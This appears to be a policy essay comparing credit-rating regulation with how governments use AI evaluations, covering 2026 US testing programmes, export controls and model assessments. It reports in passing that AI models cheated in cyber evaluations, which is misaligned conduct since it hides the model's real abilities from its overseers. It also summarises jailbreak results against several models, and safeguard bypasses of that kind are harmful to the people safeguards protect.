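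In February 1936 the Comptroller went further and prohibited banks from buying bonds that were "distinctly and predominantly speculative". He explained in a footnote that banks could find these terms in "recognized rating manuals" and needed the support of at least two manuals if a bond's eligibility was in doubt. More than 1,000 of the roughly 2,000 publicly traded bonds failed the test.

Bankers protested that the rule would give banks a false sense of security. The Missouri Bankers Association objected that the rule delegated judgement to private agencies whose records did not justify such trust. In May the Comptroller replied that directors remained responsible for their banks' investments, and that he did not intend to delegate this responsibility to the rating services. He thus added his own disclaimer but kept the prohibition. According to a book from the period that Partnoy quotes,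 dealers could almost never sell a bank a bond rated below BBB. Issuers also began to seek ratings before selling their bonds, whereas agencies had previously rated bonds only after they were on the market.

The next set of rules began with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets. Under a rule it proposed in 1973 and adopted in 1975, brokers calculating their financial cushion had to subtract a percentage, known as a haircut, from the value of each security they held. Bonds with good ratings got a smaller haircut, but only if the ratings came from a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization". The SEC did not define the term. In practice it meant the established agencies, and new ones found it very hard to qualify. Other rules followed, including one that used ratings to limit which short-term debt money market funds could buy.

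By 2001, American bank regulators were also using ratings to decide how much capital a bank needed for asset-backed securities, which pay investors from a pool of loans such as mortgages. Capital is money from a bank's owners that absorbs losses, and banks prefer to hold less of it because it is expensive. The table shows the minimum capital for a $100 million holding.

| Rating of the security | Minimum capital |
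|---|---|
| AAA or AA | $1.6 million |
| A | $4 million |
| BBB | $8 million |
| BB | $16 million |

A bank that held $100 million of ordinary home loans generally needed $4 million in capital. If it swapped them for AAA securities backed by similar loans, it needed only $1.6 million, whether or not the rating was accurate.

### Partnoy's "regulatory licence"

Partnoy thought that credit ratings had become less informative since the mid-1970s, because agencies often downgraded borrowers only after the bad news was public. He set out to explain why the agencies had still become more important and more profitable, when a business that depends on its reputation should lose customers as its product gets worse.

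His explanation was that the agencies had started selling a second product, which he called a "regulatory license": a right to favourable treatment under a rule, which a private company grants instead of the regulator. He illustrated the idea with an imaginary company that grades meat, Upton Sinclair, Inc. At first, shoppers pay attention to its grades only if they are accurate. Then the government allows people to buy only Grade A meat, and lets only a few approved companies award the grade. Sellers now need the grade even if nobody believes it, so Upton can give Grade A to meat full of fat and filler as long as the government does not withdraw its approval.

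The history fits this account fairly well. Ratings grew in importance in the 1930s and after 1973, when regulators were adding rules that used them, and their importance changed little in between. Partnoy also noted that American contracts insuring against default often depended on ratings, while comparable contracts in Hong Kong used market prices. Thomas McGuire, a senior Moody's executive, warned the SEC in 1995 that regulators' use of ratings was causing a "chronic sickness" in the business.

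A later natural experiment gives stronger evidence. In 2003 the SEC recognised a fourth agency, Dominion Bond Rating Service. *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?* (Kisgen and Strahan, 2010) found that companies Dominion rated higher than the other agencies did could then borrow more cheaply. Each extra step on the rating scale lowered the interest rate by about 0.39 percentage points, or $3.9 million a year on a billion-dollar bond. Investors could already see Dominion's ratings before the SEC recognised it, so the drop in borrowing costs came mainly from the ratings' new legal status, although recognition may also have made some investors take Dominion more seriously.

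One objection to Partnoy is that ratings still predict defaults, while an agency that only sold licences would have no reason to be right so often. He accepts the correlation but says part of it comes from late corrections, since an agency that downgrades a company just before it fails will look accurate if researchers use the final rating. In *Limits of Dodd-Frank's Rating Agency Reform* (2013), the legal scholar Claire Hill stresses that agencies have often been right, and thinks explanations of their failures have to account for this too.

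One legal scholar whom Partnoy quotes defended the rules that rely on ratings, arguing that they save regulators money and keep government out of judging individual securities. Partnoy proposed replacing ratings with credit spreads, the extra interest investors demand for holding a risky bond. Spreads react faster than ratings, but they also jump in a panic. In October 1998 most bonds lost value while most ratings stayed the same, which Partnoy counts against the ratings. A bank regulator might still prefer ratings, because a rule based on spreads could force every bank to sell during a panic.

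Partnoy had argued that some complex securities existed only to exploit the rating agencies' mistakes. The finance scholar Jayanth Varma accepted Partnoy's main recommendation but disagreed on this point. In *Partnoy on Rating Agencies*, written in 2006, a year before the market for those securities collapsed, he replied that competition between the two main agencies to build better models suggested this was "a passing phase in a maturing market".

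### Triple-A mortgages

Most of the securities that failed were slices, or tranches, of large pools of mortgages. Suppose a pool contains two loans, each with a 10% chance of default, and holders of the senior tranche lose money only if both default. If the defaults are unrelated, the chance of a loss is 1%. If the loans always default together, for example because house prices fall, it is 10%. The senior tranche can therefore be very safe or risky depending on whether the defaults are related, which few buyers could check. A 2008 New York Times article described the appeal of ratings as a kind of magic that made risky mortgages suitable for investors who knew nothing about the loans.

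Moody's gave its top rating, Aaa, to about 45,000 mortgage securities between 2000 and 2007. In 2006 alone, it gave that rating to 9,029, or more than 30 every working day (Angelides, 2010, *Opening Remarks of Chairman Phil Angelides*). Angelides chaired the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up. The securities that Moody's rated Aaa in 2006 were worth $869 billion, and it later downgraded 83% of them. House prices had fallen only about 4% from their peak when the mass downgrades began in July 2007.

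In its final report, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission called the agencies "key enablers of the financial meltdown" and found that nobody could have sold the securities without their "seal of approval". It concluded that investors relied on ratings "often blindly", and that some were obliged to use them. Those investors were not free to act on the agencies' disclaimer, even if they had read and believed it.

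The 83% figure can make the losses seem larger than they were, however, because a downgraded security does not necessarily default. NBER's *Evaluating the Role of Credit Ratings in the 2008 Crisis* summarises a study by Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig of mortgage securities without government backing. By the end of 2013, total losses were below $350 billion, about 6.5% of the securities' value before the crisis, and the AAA subprime securities had done well compared with other parts of the market. Ospina and Uhlig conclude that this challenges the view that bad ratings were a major cause of the crisis.

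The study's figures come after huge government rescues and years of low interest rates, so they do not show how the securities would have performed without that help. A bank that had borrowed heavily to buy AAA securities could also fail when their price collapsed in 2008, even if the mortgages eventually paid out. Still, the study is a good reason to separate the accuracy of the ratings from the harm done by rules and contracts that made so many institutions respond to a downgrade at once.

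### Shopping for a rating

Because the issuer pays, it can ask several agencies for a preliminary view and hire the one that offers the best grade. This practice, called rating shopping, misleads investors in the same way that publishing only the one pass from four AI tests misleads readers.

Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, showed that when issuers get several ratings and publish only the highest, ratings can be inflated even if every agency is honest and correct on average. Issuers gain little from this with simple bonds, because agencies largely agree about them, but gain more with complex securities, where agencies disagree more. If three agencies make independent errors with a standard deviation of one rating step, the highest of their ratings will be about 0.85 steps too high on average, and if the standard deviation is two steps, about 1.7 steps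 too high. More competition makes the inflation worse. With five agencies, the figures rise to about 1.2 and 2.3. Investors could correct for this if they knew how many agencies the issuer had asked, but in the model they don't.

The evidence from before the crisis is mixed. In *The Credit Rating Crisis*, Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009) found that among securities built from other asset-backed securities, tranches rated by only one agency, particularly S&P, were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008, and by more steps. Ratings shopping would produce this pattern if a single rating often means that the other agencies were less generous. But issuers may have had other reasons to get only one rating for their weakest tranches, and Benmelech and Dlugosz call the evidence suggestive.

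Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found the opposite pattern in a broader set of such securities. AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one. They also found that an agency tended to adjust its ratings upward when its competitor's assumptions were more lenient. On this account, the agencies competed to avoid giving bad ratings, so issuers did not need to hide them. Requiring issuers to disclose every preliminary rating would reduce shopping but do little to stop this competition.

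### The opinion defence in court

American courts had usually protected ratings as free speech under the First Amendment. The agencies argued that a rating is an opinion on a matter of public interest, like a newspaper editorial. In *Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank v. Morgan Stanley & Co.* (2009), investors sued Moody's, S&P and the bank Morgan Stanley over notes issued by an investment fund called Cheyne. Crowell & Moring's *Ratings Agencies May be Held Liable for Fraud for Misleading Ratings* (2009) reports that Morgan Stanley, which arranged the sale, had hired the agencies.

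The federal court in New York refused to dismiss the fraud claims. It reasoned that the usual protection did not apply because the agencies had given these ratings to a select group of investors, not to the general public. It also reasoned that an opinion could be misleading if the agency did not believe it or had no reasonable basis for it. The judge held that the standard statement in the offering documents, that a rating is an opinion and not a recommendation, was not enough to shield the agencies. Ribe, in *Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank Co. v. Morgan Stanley & Co., Inc*, describes the decision as one of the first to deny ratings the usual protection.

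The judge was deciding only whether the case could continue, and had to assume that the investors' allegations were true. In May 2012 the court also allowed claims of negligent misrepresentation, which do not require proof of intent to deceive. In *Ratings Agencies Motion for Reconsideration* (2012), Moody's, Fitch and McGraw-Hill, which owned S&P, asked the court to reconsider or allow an immediate appeal. According to *Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank v. Morgan Stanley & Co. Inc*, an account by the investors' lawyers, Robbins Geller, the defendants settled the Abu Dhabi case in April 2013, shortly before trial, so no jury decided whether the ratings were fraudulent.

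An Australian case did reach a judgment. In 2006 the bank ABN Amro designed the Rembrandt notes, which earned money by insuring corporate debts and increased their stakes after losses to win the money back. According to Mondaq's *Rating agency's duty of care to investors upheld in Australia*, S&P rated the notes AAA using information from the bank and let the bank use the rating in its marketing. Thirteen local councils in New South Wales bought the notes through a financial adviser. The Centre for Law, Markets and Regulation's *Federal Court Awards Damages in Decision Against Credit Rating Agency* reports that the notes then fell to less than 10% of their purchase price. The councils lost an estimated A$30 million (Douglas-Henry, Saunders and Hans, 2012).

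In November 2012 the Federal Court of Australia found that S&P had been negligent and had misled the councils. Jones Day's *Australian Federal Court Paves the Way for Actions against Financial Product Ratings* (2012) calls this the first known decision in the common law world that a rating agency owes potential investors a duty of care. The judge accepted that a rating is an opinion, but held that publishing one also implies that the agency reached it on reasonable grounds and with reasonable care, which S&P had not done. Three appeal judges unanimously upheld the decision in 2014 (Jones Day, *Rating Agency Liability to Investors Upheld by Australian Federal Court of Appeals*, 2014).

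The buyers' ignorance helped their case. According to Banking Day's *Councils clear to collect on CPDO claims*, the court said council officers "could never have asked the right questions" about such investments. S&P could not expect them to treat AAA as one opinion among many. CMS's *Financial lines* infers that investors who can assess a product themselves, or pay someone to do it, would find it much harder to win.

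### Taking ratings out of the rules

Congress responded to the crisis with the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010. Section 939A required federal agencies to find every rule that relied on credit ratings, remove the reference and substitute their own standard. The section was aimed at overdependence on ratings, which Partnoy had described in a statement to the SEC as the disease, with inaccurate ratings as symptoms.

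The regulators complied slowly. In 2012 bank supervisors redefined "investment grade" to mean that a borrower has adequate capacity to meet its commitments, which a bank must judge for itself. The SEC (2014) stopped using ratings to decide which asset-backed securities qualified for a quicker form of registration, and required issuers to publish data on the individual loans behind some types of security. Buyers could now, at least in principle, check a rating by examining the mortgages.

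Another part of the act, Section 939G, exposed the rating agencies to liability for their ratings, and problems arose within a day. A company that sells securities to the public files a registration statement. Accountants and other experts must consent before the company can cite them in it, and they become liable if what they said is misleading. Rule 436(g) had exempted the recognised rating agencies from both the consent requirement and the liability. Section 939G cancelled the exemption from July 22, 2010.

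The agencies refused to consent. Issuers of ordinary bonds could leave the rating out, but SEC rules required issuers of asset-backed securities to disclose any rating that the sale depended on, which they could not do without the agencies' consent. S&P, Moody's, Fitch and DBRS withdrew their ratings from public offering documents, and Ford's finance company reportedly pulled a sale of securities backed by car loans (Asset Securitization Report's *Ford Pushes Through with Offering Despite Problems in ABS Market*).

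The SEC gave way almost immediately. On July 22 a senior official announced that issuers could omit ratings for six months (Cross, 2010, *Statement Regarding the Registered Asset-Backed Securities Market*), and Ford went ahead with its $1.08 billion sale. In November the SEC extended the arrangement indefinitely (*Response of the Office of Chief Counsel*, 2010). The head of an industry group claimed that the whole public market would otherwise have closed in late January (Asset Securitization Report, *SEC Extends No Action Letter on 436(G) Repeal*). He had an interest in the outcome, but the events of July made the claim plausible.

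The agencies thus avoided the new liability, and the rating no longer appeared in the document where investors could most easily sue over a false statement. Issuers still obtained ratings, and investors still used them. Americans for Financial Reform (2022) and other signatories asked the SEC to reverse its decision, which they said contradicted the plain words of the act.

The SEC made its concession in a no-action letter, in which staff say they will not recommend enforcement if a company takes a particular step. Such letters had themselves come to look like approval. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office complained that people often take them "to imply legal interpretations and administrative action they do not contain".

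### Reliance since 2010

Removing ratings from federal rules does not seem to have ended reliance on them. In *The Use of Credit Ratings in the Delegated Management of Fixed Income Assets*, Baghai, Becker and Pitschner examined the investment rules that bond funds set for themselves and found no decline in the use of ratings after the reforms. Section 939A doesn't apply to these private rules. A fund's clients want a limit on risk that they can check easily, and a minimum rating provides one. The Federal Reserve also returned to ratings in an emergency, when it offered to buy corporate bonds in 2020. Eligibility depended largely on whether the major agencies had rated the company investment grade as of March 22, the day before the Federal Reserve announced the programme.

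*What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings* (Partnoy, 2017) concludes that the reforms failed and that regulators "thwarted Congress's intent at every turn". That is too sweeping for section 939A, since regulators removed many references to ratings, but it describes the 436(g) episode well. At the end of 2025, S&P, Moody's and Fitch still accounted for about 93% of outstanding ratings from recognised American agencies.

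Removing ratings also had drawbacks. From 2009, American insurance regulators stopped using them for mortgage securities and hired private firms to estimate losses instead. *Regulatory Reform and Risk-Taking* (Becker and Opp, 2013) found that insurers' capital requirements were much lower than they would have been under the ratings. A flawed outside opinion can still be stricter than its replacement, especially if the regulated industry helps choose the replacement.

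The threat of liability did not clearly improve the ratings either. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, found that agencies gave companies lower ratings after the act and issued more warnings about companies that did not default. Their downgrades also gave investors less information. An agency that fears lawsuits can protect itself by lowering its ratings, which is easier than making them more accurate.

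### How far the comparison with AI tests goes

AI evaluators have much less data than rating agencies to check their judgements. If an agency claims that no more than one in 1,000 of its top-rated bonds default each year, about 3,000 bond-years without a default would support the claim, by the rule of three. An agency with 1,000 such bonds would have that much data in three years. METR's list of model evaluation reports has fifteen entries. If fifteen models were each used for a year without causing a catastrophe, the true annual rate could still be as high as 18%. Evaluators can check predictions about common failures, such as harmful answers, much sooner.

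Even for ratings, a long record helped only with products similar to those the agencies had rated before. Agencies had decades of data on corporate bonds but little on subprime mortgages during a national fall in house prices. The defaults also had a common cause, so thousands of securities provided far less independent evidence than thousands of unrelated securities would have. An evaluator whose methods worked on last year's AI models has a similar problem with this year's. Copies of one model used by millions of people will also share its flaws.

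AI testers share only part of the rating agencies' conflict of interest. METR, for example, has no fee to lose by publishing bad news, though it could lose access to models. AI tests also have no equivalent of the AAA-to-D scale that made credit ratings easy to write into rules.

Partnoy's argument applies to AI once passing a particular test brings a legal advantage, such as permission to sell a model or protection from lawsuits. Developers would value the pass even if they learned nothing from it, and would prefer whichever approved evaluator gave it most readily. If a law made AI evaluators liable for their findings, some would probably refuse to let developers cite those findings, as the rating agencies did in the 436(g) episode. A developer could still release its model if outside testing were voluntary. But if the law also required the test, releases would stall as Ford's sale did,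 and the government would have to choose between delaying them and excusing the evaluators from liability.

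## How governments and laws give AI test results official weight

Under the old banking rules, a high enough grade from a rating agency gave a bond a specific legal advantage. Few AI rules work so directly. A law may require a test without setting a pass mark, or let a developer offer a test as evidence that it has met another duty. A government may use a test to allow, delay or block a release. Officials also cite results just to support an argument, for instance against a foreign competitor. In several of these cases, nobody has decided what result would be good enough.

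### New York City's bias audits

Local Law 144, which New York City began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks people for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results.

The audit is mostly arithmetic. If a tool selects 50% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants, the "impact ratio" for women is 30 divided by 50, or 0.6. The auditor calculates these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. Under a federal rule of thumb from 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination, but the city did not adopt that or any other limit. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 can therefore keep using the tool, though skipping the audit would break the law whatever the ratio.

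For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a larger difference in who gets interviewed, which is what matters to applicants. Suppose two equally large groups have bell-shaped scores whose averages differ by a fifth of a standard deviation. The impact ratio at the median is about 0.85. If the employer interviews only the top 5%, the ratio for interviews is about 0.66. The audit also does not cover age, disability, or whether high scorers do the job well.

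The published summary contains the rates and ratios but need not include any verdict on them. An employer can accurately tell applicants that its software has had an independent bias audit, whatever the results. The employer can sometimes rely on an audit that uses other employers' data.

Compliance is hard to measure. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 of the required notices to applicants. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their software influences decisions enough to be covered. An employer with poor ratios has a reason to decide that its software isn't covered, since a published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant sue under other laws. The published audits may therefore show better results than average.

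The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had received only two complaints in two years. It had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. The law has made public some figures that applicants would not otherwise have seen, but they can infer very little from a missing audit, and the publication of an audit does not mean that the company passed.

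### Tests as evidence of compliance

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. Most leading American developers signed at least its safety chapter, though Meta refused.

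Under the code, signatories should have both their own staff and qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already gone through the process, or if they searched early for suitable evaluators and found none. In the second case, they have to allow for the extra uncertainty when they assess the risk. This exception is realistic because few organisations can do the work, but it also lets a signatory follow the code without any outside test.

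The developer then compares the results with risk levels it defined itself, decides whether the risk is acceptable, and reports to the EU's AI Office. The office can question the report and the European Commission can enforce the Act, but neither approves the model before release. The code also states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Like the evaluators' own disclaimers, this statement is easy to leave out, and "signed the EU code and passed independent testing" would then sound to most buyers like European approval.

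Some American proposals would go further and reward verification with legal protection. Under a 2025 version of California's SB 813, private organisations designated by the state would have certified AI models, and a developer sued over an injury or property damage could have used the certificate as a defence. The bill stalled that year. Its supporters hoped to give developers a reason to accept outside scrutiny that they can currently refuse. But the certificate would have been what Partnoy calls a regulatory licence. The idea's success would depend on whether the state withdrew its designation from lenient certifiers, and financial regulators rarely took similar action against rating agencies.

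### The American testing agreements and Executive Order 14409

The American government's testing centre, which tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, became CAISI in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. In May 2026, it agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave it versions with fewer safeguards or none.

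The public has seen only a few of those evaluations. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the centre's earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency either. An agreement can still reassure customers before there are any results. Microsoft announced its agreements with the American and British testers in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, and said there that rigorous testing is essential to "building trust and confidence" in advanced AI.

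On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (The White House, 2026). It directs agencies to develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose.

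A model is designated as "covered" based on its power. The order does not treat models below the threshold as safe, and it provides no verdict on covered models after the 30 days. It also rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence or "preclearance". The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if developers decline to take part, the definition is too narrow or the review is too short. Critics cited in Ars Technica's *Trump plan to test AI models has a problem* (2026) feared that the order would offer "performative reassurances" while changing little about which models companies release. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), however, described the framework as voluntary "with mandatory implications".

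### The order that closed Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department used a different law to tell Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign national could use Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it shut down both models for everyone.

The export controls were apparently a response to a test result from private companies. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which gave them the full cyber abilities of the more powerful model. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and common to other models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic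 “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The government did not publish the order or its reasons at the time, so outsiders could not judge who was right.

Successful jailbreaks had not previously led to a ban. In 2024 UK AISI routinely got past the safeguards of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the model stayed on sale. There is a good argument for treating the 2026 models differently, because a jailbreak matters more when the model can write working attacks. But without a published threshold, developers could not know in advance which jailbreaks would get a model banned.

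The government lifted the restrictions in stages. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a letter of June 26 that let "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again but did not mention Fable 5. The same day, another developer announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models first to a small group whose members it had disclosed to the government. The Commerce Department ended the controls on June 30. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic for two weeks to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. In AI research, "alignment" usually means that a model pursues the goals its developers or users intend, so a reader could take this as an official finding about how Fable behaves, though the government published no test to support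 one.

Mayer Brown considers the legal basis novel. The Commerce Department had long advised companies that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology, was not an export. One of Anthropic's customers, which had employees in Canada, sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic supported government power to stop unsafe releases under a "transparent, fair, clear" process set by law.

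### Why secrecy suggests approval

The US government finished its voluntary testing framework in early August, but a White House official gave no details of how it would measure models or report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). On September 10, CBS News (2026) reported that the framework was still not public. The nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued for the documents. The administration reached an agreement with the group that month but later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

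Suppose a company then releases a powerful model. The public knows that the government tests such models, and has known since June that it is willing to shut one down. People would naturally conclude that officials saw this model and found nothing serious enough to stop it. Nobody has to claim that the model passed, and there is no report with a disclaimer to correct the impression.

How much a model's release should reassure people depends on three probabilities they can't see: that the government tested the model (t), that the test would detect a serious flaw (d), and that officials would block the model if it did (b). If officials never block sound models, learning that a model was released multiplies the odds of a flaw by 1 − t × d × b. The table starts from a 20% probability of a flaw.

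| Tested (t) | Test finds the flaw (d) | Officials block it (b) | Probability of a flaw after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 11% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 19% |

A reader who assumes the first row when the third is true will be far too reassured. For a danger the benchmark doesn't cover, such as help with biological weapons, d is zero and the release provides no reassurance. Officials might also block a sound model for political reasons, which would further weaken the inference.

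Secrecy can also encourage suspicion. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) covers the Protect Democracy lawsuit under a headline about the framework possibly hiding corruption. Without access to the results, there is little evidence for either suspicion or reassurance.

It makes sense to keep test questions and details of successful attacks secret, because developers could train their models on the questions and criminals could use the details. These reasons don't apply to a list of tested models, the test dates, the subjects covered and a statement of whether officials made any decision about release. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes that government-funded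 research centres with security clearance should assess the standard, and that NIST should publish criteria for choosing "trusted partners". Such criteria are needed because people may assume that the government has approved the security of any company it selects for early access.

### What CAISSI still publishes

In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented the executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Republican Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House asking it to let the centre publish its research again (Senator Budd's office, 2026).

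The Associated Press reported in November that CAISSI had "stopped publishing its research" and that, according to two anonymous former officials, its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026)). The centre's annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. One director left within days of being hired in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now fills in. Some observers fear political influence over the centre's findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more money and attention.

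The centre still publishes some work. NIST lists an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in July, and one of its successor, GLM-5.3, released in September, as well as joint work with UK AISI. CAISI has also published guidance on handling incidents during AI training and testing, and a draft, open for comment until February 2027, on measuring how much AI helps people with a task. But NIST's list includes no report devoted to an American model since the joint tests with the British in 2024.

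The centre's published work is therefore selective, though this isn't visible from any single report. Even if every finding were correct, a reader would learn a lot about weaknesses in Chinese models and very little about those in American ones. American models appear mainly as comparisons. For example, the assessment of GLM-5.2 includes a recent government score for Claude Mythos Preview.

Evaluations may also gain official weight through government purchasing. NIST lists an agreement for the centre to support AI evaluation when the General Services Administration buys systems for federal agencies. A purchasing officer needs a yes or no for each system, so someone will have to turn the centre's scores into a decision.

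### Reports on Chinese models

The clearest example of test results being used as an argument is the centre's evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. In autumn 2025 the centre compared three DeepSeek models with American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that the DeepSeek models lagged behind in "performance, cost, security and adoption". Lutnick went further and said the results showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The tests covered only one company, so they could not support conclusions about foreign AI in general. Adoption is also not a safety property, although it matters to a government concerned about market share.

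In one of the serious findings, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of clearly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. A gap that large is unlikely to come from small differences in test setup. But the centre warned in 2024 that such comparisons are unreliable, partly because of how it had tuned its test software, and that warning applies to Chinese models too.

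The result then gained authority from the institution's name. Longterm Wiki's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the evaluation a credibility rating of five out of five. It notes that the rating is "inherited" from NIST as the publisher, so the rating reflects NIST's reputation rather than a check of this evaluation.

The centre's later work is more careful. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) concludes that the model was "probably" the most capable downloadable model when it was released, but that it trailed the best American models. To rule out errors in its setup, the centre reproduced two results Z.ai had reported. It also used Z.ai's recommended prompt for mathematics, without which the scores would have been 5–10% lower. These steps address part of the problem that made the 2024 comparison unreliable.

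Even so, the size of the gap depends heavily on the test.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building exploits for a web browser's code | 21% | 38% | 41% | 57% |
| Rewriting software in another language | 42% | 61% | 78% | 80% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91% | 91% | 96% | 93% |
| Advanced school mathematics (SMT 2025) | 98% | 96% | 99% | 95% |

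Officials who wanted to show that Chinese AI was far behind could cite the first two rows, and Z.ai could cite the last two. Most of the models score near the top on the science and mathematics tests, so these tests are poor at separating strong models. The gap in cyber skills is better supported because UK AISI found a similar gap in its own tests, with GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best models, depending on task length.

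The comparison of safeguards is harder to interpret. The centre tested the American models with the filters that the public gets, but it ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers rather than through Z.ai's online service, which might have given different results. This is a fair way to measure what a criminal could do, since anyone can download the model, but it could mislead a company that plans to use Z.ai's service. In the tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, and no publicly known attack hijacked it when it was working as an agent. However, it never refused any of ten tasks that involved building exploits without an openly malicious purpose.

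The topics covered can also change. Ro Khanna, a Democratic member of Congress, complained in August that the centre had reportedly stopped publishing findings on political content manipulation in Chinese models (Khanna (2026)). The GLM-5.2 assessment has no section on such manipulation. A reader who compared that assessment with the DeepSeek evaluation might conclude that the problem had gone away, although the newer report contains no evidence either way.

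Companies also use these reports against competitors. In September, Anthropic researchers cited the centre's finding that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open model, alongside their own finding that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). The same techniques did not work on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but acknowledged that GLM-5.3 could help people defend their systems. The government's finding supports the article's claim about capability, while the comparison of safeguards rests on Anthropic's own tests.

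CAISSI's mandate makes the centre look less neutral. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its tasks include assessing "adversary" systems and working to ensure American "dominance" of international standards. Its measurements may still be right, and the British results suggest that at least some are. But a critical report on a Chinese model also serves the centre's other goals, so findings that someone else has reproduced deserve more weight.

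### The bills before Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced models, but none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | What it would add |
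|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, Representative Lori Trahan | Power to block, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, Senator Adam Schiff | Approval required before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for harm to third parties, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Only the MONITOR Act would require an official to approve each advanced model. A regulator that only has the power to block models can stay silent because it found a model safe, had no time to look, or could not prove a danger. Under the MONITOR Act, the regulator's silence would keep a model off the market, so the public could correctly conclude that an official had approved any model that appeared.

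One argument for this change is that the government already makes such decisions. The June directive closed two models without a published standard, and officials reopened them without one. A law could set out what evidence counts, require officials to give reasons, and give courts something to review. It would also cover developers who decline to volunteer. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that American vetting currently "has little influence over real outcomes".

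The strongest objection is that the tests may not be good enough for deciding which models to approve. UK AISI thought in 2024 that the science was too young for certification, and in 2026 models were still cheating in its cyber evaluations. If the regulator's tests caught only half of all flawed models, it would approve the rest. The regulator could demand stronger evidence, but that would also delay more models that are sound. Delays can also make people less safe. The June directive took Mythos 5 away from people who were using it to protect critical infrastructure, and they were the first to get it back.

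An approval would also be easier to misread than an evaluation. If the regulator tested only whether a model helps with cyberattacks and biological weapons, buyers might take its approval to cover bias, reliability or suitability for children. Developers would have an incentive to design models to pass the official tests, and established companies could afford the process more easily than new ones. The regulator would need far more staff than CAISI has, and enough independence to approve or refuse models regardless of a company's connections to the White House.

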